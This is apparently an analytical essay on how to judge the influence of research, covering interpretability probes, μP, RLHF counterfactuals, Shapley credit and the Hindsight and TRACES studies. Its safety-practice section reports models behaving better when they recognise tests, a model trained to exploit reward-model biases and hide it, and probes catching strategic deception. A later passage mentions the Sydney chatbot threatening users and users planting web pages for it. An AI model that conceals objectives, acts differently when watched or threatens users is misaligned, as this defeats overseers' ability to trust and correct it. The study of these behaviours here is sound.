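Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they add a kind of psychology that studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They call interpretability a largely qualitative science that relies on human judgment. They think mathematics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, since nobody can write down a formula that separates photographs of dogs from those of cats.

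They would like theory to test four assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that features correspond to directions in the activations, that mechanisms occupy identifiable parts of a network, that only a few features matter on any one input, and that complicated computations consist of simpler ones. They also hope an account of training will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by explaining why networks have the mechanisms they have.

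The modular addition result fits the analogy only partly, because Nanda and colleagues described their network in exact mathematical terms. Their description is mathematical and predictive, as learning mechanics requires, but it starts from a finished network and does not derive that network from its training. It is best classed as a theory of one trained network, which places it within the science of deep learning on Hobbhahn's definition but outside both narrower definitions. The calculation by Rubin and colleagues belongs to learning mechanics. Anyone who counts both as successes of "theory" should say which definition they are using.

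Simon and colleagues also describe a recent split among interpretability researchers. The ambitious camp wants a full explanation of how networks work, while the pragmatic camp mostly wants interventions that help in particular cases. The modular addition result encouraged the ambitious camp because it showed that at least one network could be understood in such detail. Nanda likewise regards his *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* as an important proof of concept, and finds the specific algorithm and the insights into grokking much less interesting. He adds that real models are far more complicated, and that perhaps less AI alignment effort should go into mechanistic interpretability. In late 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic work.

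Ambitious interpretability researchers can point to a mechanism that holds up when tested by intervention, even if nobody uses it, but pragmatic researchers have to show that a method that uses a model's internals beats the alternatives at something developers need.

### What has reached safety practice

Internal analysis can help check whether good behavior in tests can be trusted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, addressed the worry that a model might behave well because it recognizes a test. Researchers identified internal representations connected with that recognition, suppressed them and ran tests again. In some settings the model then misbehaved more often. This is a causal test similar to the ablations in modular addition, but researchers understand this model far less well.

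Researchers have also practiced auditing models with a known flaw. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and behavioral attacks. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result shows that access helps an auditor. It does not isolate what interpretability added, because a team may find the objective by searching the training data without examining any activations.

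Most of the direct comparisons involve probes. A probe takes the vector of activations $h$ that a model produces while processing some text and computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v\cdot h+b)}}$$

as the probability that the text has some property, such as harmful intent. Researchers fit $v$ and $b$ to labeled examples, which makes this ordinary logistic regression with activations as its input.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which compared probes with SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that combined about twenty features fitted them and did well on similar requests, but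 was clearly worse than the ordinary probes on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team concluded that it should give SAE research lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar results on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested conditions that might have favored SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

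These results cover detection with labeled examples, and do not show that SAEs are useless. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no labeled examples of it, but an SAE's list of candidate features may still suggest where to look. Ordinary probes cannot do this, because someone must first decide what they should detect.

Probes have done better as monitors. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested them on deceptive responses by a 70-billion-weight Llama model. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. The group still judged this insufficient as a defense. Even a 1 percent false alarm rate would be a heavy burden for a service with millions of conversations, and the deception came from test scenarios built by researchers.

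Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Companies have since adapted the method to products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes failed when inputs were much longer than the training examples. They designed new ones, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini against misuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with separate classifiers in a system that passes only suspicious exchanges on to checks that need more computation. The system used about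 a fortieth of the baseline classifier's computation and refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Those figures describe the whole system, so only part of the result can be credited to the probes.

Research on model internals has therefore succeeded if success is judged by use in deployed systems, but none of these studies measures a reduction in actual harm.

### What makes a probe work

Logistic regression is much older than deep learning, and fitting a probe to a network doesn't require knowing how the network computes anything. A probe is not mechanistic under the narrow technical definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, because it makes no causal claim. It may detect harmful requests from features that the model never uses when it answers. The broad technical definition includes probes simply because they read activations. Whether Google's monitors are a success for mechanistic interpretability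 therefore depends on the definition.

The observation that features often correspond to directions explains more. If a model represents harmful intent along one direction, a probe can find that direction from relatively few examples and may recognize harmful intent in unfamiliar requests. Researchers had evidence of such structure by 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found that they could solve some analogies by adding and subtracting word vectors. Theorists have since proposed explanations for this empirical regularity, but developers did not need them to build a probe.

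However, a working probe is only weak evidence for a single meaningful direction. If each activation vector has 4,000 numbers and there are 2,000 examples in general position, some linear rule will fit any labels, even random ones. The probe therefore has to succeed on new examples, and even then it may rely on a mixture of properties that tend to accompany the one it is meant to detect. To show that the model itself uses the direction, researchers would have to change the activations along it and see whether the model's behavior changes in the expected way.

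Google DeepMind's comparison comes closest to separating these explanations. Both kinds of detector learned from labeled examples and the same model's activations, but only one used the dictionary of features from interpretability research. The detector without the dictionary did better on unfamiliar requests. For this task, most of the credit goes to ordinary classification and to the information already in the activations. Interpretability researchers deserve some credit for showing developers that the information was there and for running the comparison that counted against their own tool.

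## How to judge what would have happened without a contribution

Google monitors Gemini with probes, which interpretability researchers had worked on for years before that. To credit those researchers with the monitors, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if they had worked on something else. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so claims about it depend on indirect evidence, such as who else was close to the same result. People also make at least three kinds of comparison, and a contribution can earn credit under one but not another.

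### Necessity, contribution and acceleration

Let X be a piece of research and Y an outcome, such as a monitor in routine use.

- **Necessity:** without X, Y would not have happened.
- **Contribution:** X belonged to a set of things that actually happened and together sufficed for Y, and the rest of the set would not have sufficed without X.
- **Acceleration:** X brought Y forward by some length of time.

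The last condition in the contribution test keeps out irrelevant events. Without it, we could add the weather to any sufficient set and credit the weather with the result.

In the invented story of the proof and the detector, the proof passes the contribution test because the engineer relied on it, but fails the necessity test because a colleague was about to build the same detector. If the colleague needed another three months, the company got three months of extra protection because of the proof. Researchers' survey estimates of how much slower progress would have been without a line of work measure something like this acceleration.

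A research result is necessary for a later advance if the advance would never have happened without it, which is the extreme case of acceleration. Few results are necessary in that sense, so a claim of necessity usually makes sense only with a deadline, such as that the advance would not have happened by a given year without the result.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

The philosopher David Lewis based his 1973 analysis of causation on the necessity test. In his account, event B depends causally on event A if B would not have happened without A, and A is a cause of B if a chain of such dependences leads from A to B.

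The simple test fails when more than one cause was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose two people drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. If we remove one match, the other still burns the forest, so neither was necessary. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about what a theory should imply about them.

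Pre-emption is different because only one of the candidate causes produces the effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy, but clearly she broke it and Billy did not. Lewis's chains of dependence identify Suzy as the cause if Billy sees her throw and keeps his rock in his hand. Once he has given up, the shattering depends on Suzy's rock in flight, which depends on her throw. If Billy throws anyway, the chain fails because his rock would have shattered the bottle even if hers had vanished in flight.

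Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with both kinds of case by writing down equations for how each event depends on others. For the bottle, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the equations are

$$\text{hit}_S=\text{throw}_S,\qquad \text{hit}_B=\text{throw}_B\,(1-\text{hit}_S),\qquad \text{shatter}=\max(\text{hit}_S,\text{hit}_B)$$

Suzy's throw was a cause because, if we hold $\text{hit}_B$ (whether Billy's rock hits the bottle) at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw, the bottle stays whole. Billy's throw fails the corresponding test. For the forest fire, Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition lets us suppose that one match was absent. The fire then depends on the other match, so each match is a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision lets us hold events fixed only as they actually occurred, so the two matches together are the cause and each is only part of it.

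The equations distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's only because they include which rock hit the bottle. For research, that kind of detail comes from citations, code and dated notes. If we know only that two groups had an idea and that a company now uses it, we can't tell overdetermination from pre-emption. The claim that theorists would have obtained the modular addition algorithm anyway concerns work they had not yet done, so it resembles a case in which Billy had not yet thrown his rock.

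### Multiple discovery

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that two or more people usually make a scientific discovery independently, so the discovery would usually have happened without any one of them. He thought discoveries made by only one person were the ones that needed explaining. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and the rest had more. Any such list is incomplete, since scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first.

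Merton thought individual scientists could matter even when others made the same discoveries. He and Barber found that Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, which he shared with 30 other people in all. Someone else could have made each discovery without Kelvin, but replacing all his contributions would have taken many people.

Researchers studying very wide networks have also made overlapping discoveries. In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, so its outputs on any list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. This happens because each output is a sum of many small independent terms, so the central limit theorem applies. Lee and colleagues and Matthews and colleagues extended the result to deep networks in concurrent work in 2017 and 2018. If either group had not done this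 work, the field would still have had a version of the result from the other. But Lee and colleagues made the layers infinitely wide one after another, while Matthews and colleagues widened them all together, which is harder and closer to how developers enlarge real networks. The two groups made the same discovery if we describe it as extending Neal's result to deep networks, but not if we also specify how the layers widen.

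When several groups are pursuing the same discovery, each may speed it up even if the discovery is nearly certain. Suppose three groups work independently, each with a constant chance of success per month and an average wait of two years. The first success then takes eight months on average. With only two groups it would take twelve, so each group's participation brings the discovery forward by an average of four months. Real groups read one another's papers and hire one another's students, so the number of independent backups is usually smaller than the number of groups.

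### Dividing credit with Shapley values

Suppose a safety method needs engineering plus either a theorem or a toy model, and all three exist. If either the theorem or the toy model were missing, the other would be enough, so the necessity test gives both zero credit, even though the method needs at least one of them. The test can also assign too much credit. If a method needs all three of its contributions, each gets full credit, for a total of 300 percent.

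In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule under which the shares always add up to the whole. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ contributors, and let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of them could achieve without the rest. Contributor $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average of what $i$ adds over every order in which the contributors could arrive. In the example, there are six orders:

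| Order of arrival | Arrival that completes the method |
|---|---|
| Engineering, theorem, toy model | Theorem |
| Engineering, toy model, theorem | Toy model |
| Theorem, engineering, toy model | Engineering |
| Theorem, toy model, engineering | Engineering |
| Toy model, engineering, theorem | Engineering |
| Toy model, theorem, engineering | Engineering |

Engineering completes the method in four of the six possible orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. The theorem and the toy model get 1/6 each. These shares seem fairer than giving engineering all the credit and the other two none, but they depend on choices we can't make from the history alone.

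One such choice is which contributors to list. If we treat the theorem and the toy model as a single contributor called "research", engineering and research get 1/2 each. If we instead keep them separate and add a second toy model that would also have sufficed, engineering gets 3/4 and the other three get 1/12 each, so the theorem's share halves because someone else published a toy model. Incomplete lists are also hard to avoid. When Chan described the history of wide networks, he credited the proof for deep networks to Lee and colleagues alone, and added Matthews and colleagues after a reader pointed them out.

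The shares also require guesses about combinations that never occurred. Let $q$ be the chance that engineers with only the toy model would have arrived at the method, and suppose that engineers with the theorem were certain to. The shares are then

$$\text{engineering}=\frac{3+q}{6},\qquad \text{theorem}=\frac{3-2q}{6},\qquad \text{toy model}=\frac{q}{6}$$

The theorem's share is 1/6 if $q=1$, 1/3 if $q=1/2$, and 1/2 if $q=0$. Nobody has measured $q$, because nobody has observed what would have happened without the theorem. Shapley values also average over all possible orders of the contributions and ignore the actual order, so they do not distinguish a contribution that caused the result from one that could have caused it but came too late. For example, a toy model published after the method was already in use gets the same share as one that inspired the method.

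### What μP does

Maximal update parametrization (μP) is a real case in which engineers may have needed either an elaborate theory or a toy model. It addresses the problem of tuning large networks. Trying many learning rates on a network with billions of weights is too expensive, so developers would like to tune a small network and copy its settings. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) shows why simply copying them fails. As image classifiers grew from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer, the best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten. At the narrowest network's best rate, the widest one either did very badly or diverged during training.

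A small example from the same paper explains the problem. Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons, no nonlinear operations, input weights $u_i$ and output weights $v_i$, so that its output is $f(x)=\sum_i v_iu_i\,x$. Under the standard rules, $u_i$ starts with variance 1 and $v_i$ with variance $1/n$. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to $v_i$ and $\theta v_i$ to $u_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the data and is about the same size at every width. The output becomes

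$$f(x)=\Big(\sum_i u_iv_i+\theta\sum_i u_i^2+\theta\sum_i v_i^2+\theta^2\sum_i u_iv_i\Big)x$$

The sum of the $u_i^2$ is about $n$, so a single step changes the output of a network with 8,192 neurons about 32 times as much as that of a network with 256.

Under μP, $v_i$ starts with variance $1/n^2$, and the learning rate is $1/n$ for the output weights and $n$ for the input weights. The two middle terms become $(\theta/n)\sum u_i^2$ and $n\theta\sum v_i^2$, which are both about $\theta$ at any width. The remaining terms shrink as the network grows. For deeper networks trained by gradient descent, the rules are as follows, where $d$ is the size of the input and $\eta$ is the setting a developer tunes:

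| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting variance | $1/d$ | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ |
| Learning rate | $\eta n$ | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ |

The researchers tuned settings on a model with 13 million weights, then used them to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, and beat its published results. The tuning took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also transferred settings from a model with 40 million weights to the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 and beat its published results, using 7 percent of the pre-training compute for tuning. These results show that transfer works, but some of the improvement may have come from careful tuning that the original models never had.

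It is less clear how widely developers use μP. Chickering (2025) reports in *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice* that researchers have validated μP on models of up to 13 billion weights, and mentions "anecdotal rumors" that several large companies use it at much greater scale. Chan says in *Quick paper review* that engineers he talked to had not found the academic theories useful for large language models. Both reports are second-hand, and companies seldom publish their training recipes.

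### Where μP came from

μP descends from two lines of research that both went by the name "mean-field theory". In one, Poole, Schoenholz and others at Google Brain studied signal propagation, which is how the size and similarity of activations change from layer to layer in a network with random weights. Greg Yang, who later led the work on μP, collaborated with Schoenholz. The other line concerned training. Around 2018 four groups worked out the "rich" infinite-width limit for two-layer networks, while work on the neural tangent kernel described the "lazy" one, with its frozen features.

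Yang then developed Tensor Programs, a general method for calculating what happens to a network as its width grows. A researcher writes the whole computation, including training, as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple functions. A theorem then gives the statistical distribution of the numbers at each step. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) applied the method to a broad family of scaling rules. They proved that any stable rule in the family under which the network learns produces either feature learning or frozen features, but not both. They proposed μP as the rule that lets every layer learn as much as it can without becoming unstable. In a network with one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the 2018 mean-field limit.

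Yang and Hu also describe earlier work that came close to μP. Other groups had proposed mean-field limits for deeper networks, but with unusual starting weights, some of which leave the network stuck at its initial function. One study had classified part of the same family for a single hidden layer, and another had reported that the standard rules make training unstable. For the acceleration test, this work suggests that without Yang, someone else might have found μP within a few years, though none of these groups had yet derived rules that practitioners could use.

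### Whether a toy model would have been enough

Chan argued in *Quick paper review* that researchers could have found techniques like μP by experiment or with a toy model, such as the linear network Yang uses to derive much of the scaling.

Other short derivations of μP support him. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) starts with a network of width $N$ whose features stop changing during training as $N$ becomes large, and multiplies its output by a constant $\alpha$. To keep training stable, the learning rate must vary as $\alpha^{-2}$, and each step then changes the activations by about $1/(\alpha\sqrt N)$. Setting $\alpha=1/\sqrt N$ makes that change independent of width, as μP requires. The multiplier comes from a 2019 paper by Chizat and colleagues, so the main ingredient was available a year before μP. Researchers had also used similarly rough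 calculations to find the Xavier and He rules for initial weights.

However, the people who wrote these derivations already knew the answer, which makes a short route look easier to find than it was. Finding the rules by experiment alone would also have been hard. The table has six exponents, one for each combination of setting and layer type, and five candidate values for each would give 15,625 possible tables. An experimenter could do far better than blind search by measuring how much each layer changes during training, but would need a reason to measure that. Adjusting the learning rate alone would not have been enough. In *Tensor Programs V*, a wide transformer under the standard rules with a tuned learning rate still did worse than the same transformer under μP.

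The theory also provided an argument that no other rule in the family was better. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) states conditions on the size of each layer's weights and updates, and proves that μP is the only stable rule in the family that satisfies them for almost every learning rate once the network is wide enough. Chickering derives the rules for new architectures from a few shortcuts, such as treating the updates as independent random numbers. He admits that this assumption is false, and traces the shortcuts back to Tensor Programs and the theory of random matrices. So the simple method that practitioners use today also depended on that theory.

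Experiments also contributed a good deal. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes infinite width and does not fully explain why transfer works so well at practical sizes. Transfer is useful only if the best settings also stabilize quickly as a network grows, and a result about the limit does not guarantee that. According to Chickering, the first mathematical proof that learning rates transfer under μP was Hayou's in 2025, three years after the first large demonstrations. *Tensor Programs V* reported transfer across depth, batch size and training time on purely experimental evidence. Yang's later theory of depth covered only blocks with a single weight matrix, and covering transformers took further work by Dey and colleagues.

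Chan took a more favorable view of deep learning theory because of the tradition behind μP, especially the signal-propagation work, which he had missed when he credited μP to one brilliant person. He did not withdraw the argument about toy models. The two views are compatible because a short derivation bears on whether the theory was necessary, while μP's development from earlier work shows that the theory contributed.

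Evidence that makes an individual look replaceable can also make the field look more important, which Chan does not discuss. The more people were working on ideas closely related to Yang's, the less difference removing him alone would have made. But removing the whole tradition would also have removed the people best placed to replace him.

If the outcome is some workable way to choose learning rates for large networks, theory was probably not necessary, since developers could fit a rough rule to their own training runs. If the outcome is μP as published, theory clearly contributed, though the near misses suggest that it brought the result forward by years at most. Calculating a Shapley value would require an estimate of $q$, the chance that engineers would have found the result with the toy model alone, and Chan and the admirers of the theory disagree about that chance.

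### How much sooner reinforcement learning from human feedback arrived

People have made numerical estimates of the acceleration from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of language models against a reward model. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) looked back on his part in developing RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. RLHF came from experiment and engineering more than from deep learning theory, but the same problems arise in judging its influence.

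Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train on expensive human judgments. His first project at OpenAI was surprisingly successful, but a prototype with language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Other colleagues later brought the method into production.

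Some safety researchers think work on RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable and so hastening dangerous systems. Christiano replied that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined" that someone would develop it. This fits his account of the early skepticism, since few others were in a position to develop RLHF in 2017 and more were later. How much a contribution sped up AI therefore depends on the date at which we imagine removing it.

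Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that RLHF was the main difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. He argued that if RLHF had been bound to happen anyway, someone would have used it sooner. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his point. He added that the only other company with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where much of the staff had come from OpenAI. Anthropic's pipeline is therefore poor evidence that researchers without ties to OpenAI would have developed the method.

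After some argument about money, the two arrived at estimates of delay:

| What we imagine removing | Delay to very powerful AI | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |

Christiano called the first figure a wild guess. It follows from his estimate that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days. Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he thought the extra money would go more directly toward very powerful AI and allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified competition. Neither figure for ChatGPT is an estimate for RLHF itself. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make his figure for RLHF at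 least 4 to 8 weeks if the delay divides in the same proportion.

Christiano objected that under Habryka's way of assigning credit, the influences on AI investment would total far more than 100 percent, though he later qualified this. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, one hundred independent influences of $10 billion each would produce that spread, because independent effects add as squares and $100\times10^2=100^2$. The individual effects can therefore add up to much more than the total variation. The differences made by removing one influence at a time need not sum to the whole, unlike Shapley values, which do so by construction.

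The main factual dispute was about how well ChatGPT would have done without RLHF. Christiano thought it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead, since people were mostly reacting to a free and convenient interface and had not noticed how much the models had improved. Habryka replied that examples give developers much less control over what a chatbot must not say. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began to insult and threaten users. Habryka took this as a test of the alternative, because Microsoft had reportedly trained Sydney without RLHF. Christiano answered that the training had been poor, and pointed to faults that other models trained without RLHF did not have. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted pages for it to find. Given these differences, Sydney's failure cannot show how well the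 best available substitute for RLHF would have worked.

Habryka also remembered people defending their RLHF research by saying both that others would have done it anyway and that their own work made a difference. If others would have done the work anyway, the researchers normally deserve less credit for improving safety as well as less blame for speeding up AI. The two claims are consistent only if the alternative to their work would have sped up AI about as much but improved safety less. For instance, a chatbot trained on examples might have attracted the same investment without giving safety researchers any experience with learned reward models.

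Having a method early helps only if people can use the extra time. Christiano wanted RLHF partly as a basis for more ambitious techniques, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He conceded that most of this follow-up work did not do well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only with later models. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than proved necessary. He found the most compelling argument against his own impact to be that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent those years on approaches that work better at small scale.

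## What studies of research influence have measured

Christiano and Habryka were guessing about one method that both knew well. Other researchers have tried to measure influence across whole fields by counting citations, surveying people it might have affected, or tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them. A large study of interpretability uses citations and a survey, but it covers natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with computer systems that handle human language, and does not look at safety. The best-known tracing studies are Project Hindsight and TRACES, two American projects of the 1960s that reached almost opposite conclusions about basic research.

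### Interpretability in language research

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined the complaint that interpretability gives engineers little they can act on and so hardly affects how they build models. They studied what they call interpretability and analysis, which includes every paper that tries to better understand how NLP systems behave or work internally.

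Mosbach and colleagues began with all the papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, and added every paper that cites or is cited by one of them. The resulting citation graph has 185,384 papers. Authors submit to these conferences under subject headings called tracks, and interpretability has had its own since 2020. For papers published elsewhere, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract. It was right about whether a paper belonged to interpretability 78 percent of the time on one test set and 88 percent on another. The researchers also checked their findings on papers whose track they knew.

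One study compared NLP research tracks by how often a random paper from one track has more citations than a random paper from another in the same year. This keeps a few famous papers from deciding the result. For 2023, an interpretability paper beat a machine translation paper 57.1 percent of the time. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other parts of NLP, though other tracks draw outside citations at similar rates. Interpretability papers also often lay on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. By this measure of centrality, they ranked second, behind papers on large language models.

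Two members of the group then read the titles and abstracts of several hundred influential papers and sorted them by theme. They used Semantic Scholar, the academic search service that supplied the data, to identify "highly influential" citations. Among the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability, 22 had at least one such citation to an interpretability paper. Most of the 50 introduced popular datasets, models or methods. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the most influential work elsewhere in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but was probably not driven by them.

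The researchers found more influence on less famous papers. Of 456 papers from outside the field that had a highly influential citation to one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed a new method. For example, several methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. This contradicts the claim that interpretability never leads to new methods, but it doesn't show how often new methods depend on interpretability, because the researchers chose the 456 papers for having such a citation.

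### What people in the field thought

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and drew 138 responses, 61 percent of them from people who did not work on interpretability. Almost all respondents (133) called interpretability and analysis work important. Their most common reason was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do. Half mentioned improving what models can do.

Among respondents who work outside interpretability, 60 percent had taken research ideas from the field and 65 percent had changed their view of what models can do because of it. Only nine of the 138 reported no effect on their work. Seventy-two percent of respondents considered interpretability very important for work on bias, and 63 percent for work on reasoning, but 31 percent considered it unimportant for engineering large language models. Engineering received the lowest rating of the survey's five subjects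 and is the closest of them to what AI companies do.

Mosbach and colleagues also asked whether progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower, or impossible, without interpretability findings. Most respondents thought it would have been slower but not impossible. In terms of the acceleration test, they thought interpretability had sped up progress, but they were not asked by how much. A respondent who imagined a delay of two weeks could have given the same answer as one who imagined two years.

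Respondents rated interpretability's effect lower if they worked on it, read more of it than of other topics, or often used its concepts. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may judge better because they know the work better. But the two groups may also have been judging different papers, since specialists read the average paper in their field while outsiders mostly see famous ones. If a few papers account for most of a field's influence, specialists could be right about the typical paper and outsiders right about the field's total effect.

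### What citations and surveys leave open

A citation shows that researchers knew of a paper, or at least wanted readers to think they did. They may cite a result because they built on it, because they disagree with it, or because a reviewer asked them to. The label "highly influential" narrows this down but still describes a paper's text rather than how the project developed. Learning whether a team would have designed its method differently without an interpretability finding would require reading its notes or asking its members. Missing citations are also hard to interpret, as the Princeton work on word senses showed.

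The survey asked people directly, but its respondents chose to take part. They heard of it through mailing lists, social media and the researchers' own contacts, and people who dislike interpretability had little reason to spend time on it. PhD students made up 41 percent of the sample. It included five full professors and only one industry practitioner who was not a researcher, so the results provide very little evidence about what companies use. One respondent raised the comparison that matters most to anyone deciding what to fund, complaining that the questions covered only whether interpretability helps and not whether the same people and money would have achieved more elsewhere.

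The choice of conferences leaves out much of the work that safety researchers care about. The starting points did not include the main machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) or the forum posts and company web pages where much mechanistic interpretability work appears. For example, Sharkey's first SAE results came out as a forum post. Some papers from these places entered the graph through citations, and respondents named a few, but Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed influential work.

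Their definition also makes it hard to divide credit between interpretability and experiment. A dataset that tests whether a model repeats stereotypes counts as interpretability and analysis, even though it measures only outputs, not the network's internals. Studies of model robustness count too. The category is close to Hobbhahn's science of deep learning, restricted to language. A success credited to it may therefore be a success for ordinary experiments, and the published percentages do not separate interpretability from experiment.

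### Project Hindsight

Tracing studies avoid some of these problems by starting with a technology in use and working backward. In July 1965 Harold Brown, who directed research and engineering at the US Department of Defense, set up Project Hindsight to find out what the department's research had contributed to its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the final report, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

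Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. In each, they looked for science or technology that its predecessor had not used. They asked the engineers responsible where the idea had come from, interviewed the person or read the document they named, and repeated this until they reached the originators. They recorded what they found as "events", each a new idea and the work that first showed it to be feasible. Each team had about three months. Together they documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

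Hindsight's final report classified 91 percent of its 710 events as research in technology and 9 percent as research in science. In 98 percent of the science events, the researcher was mainly responding to a practical problem. Summaries of Hindsight usually put the share of undirected research, which scientists pursue out of curiosity, at 0.3 percent of all events. The final report's figures roughly agree. About 64 events were in science, and the 2 percent of those without a practical motive comes to one or two events. Two events would be 0.28 percent of the total. Even if the 710 were a random sample, a count of two would be compatible with a true share from about 0.03 to 1 percent.

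The researchers' motives were just as practical. In 61 percent of events they had a particular system in mind, and in another 27 percent they wanted to meet a general technological need. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something: the transistor and other solid-state devices, and a type of battery. More often, scientists helped engineers improve a process already in use by explaining how it worked. Theorists have so far played a similar part in work on reward-model overoptimization.

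The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering warned that Project Hindsight had examined only recent additions to knowledge and that nobody could use it to judge the value of the whole stock of it, though critics read the study as an attack on basic science. The final report says it is doubtful that people who did not know wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. It also explains that older science contributes to weapons without appearing among the study's technology events, because engineers learn Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations at university and look up the rest in handbooks. Less than 16 percent of the events drew on science from after 1935. The others applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation.

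### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study of its own from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows the history of five innovations:

- magnetic ferrites, compounds that early computers used for memory
- the video tape recorder
- oral contraceptives
- the electron microscope
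- matrix isolation, a technique for studying short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas

The researchers sorted the key events behind each innovation into research without a mission, research with a mission, and development and application. About 70 percent of the events were research without a mission, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Some dated from the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for example, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, and ends with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

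Each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The Defense Department found that research aimed at its own problems had produced most of what its weapons used, while the National Science Foundation found that innovations depended heavily on the kind of research it funded. Neither was necessarily dishonest, since each studied the outcomes it cared about and used rules that seemed natural to it.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
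|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 20 weapons and other military equipment | Five major civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | About 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
| What the researchers traced | Advances over a predecessor | The main research and development behind the innovation |
| Share of events from science | 9 percent | No directly comparable figure |
| Share from research without a practical aim | 0.1 to 0.3 percent | About 70 percent |

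### How much of the difference comes from the time window

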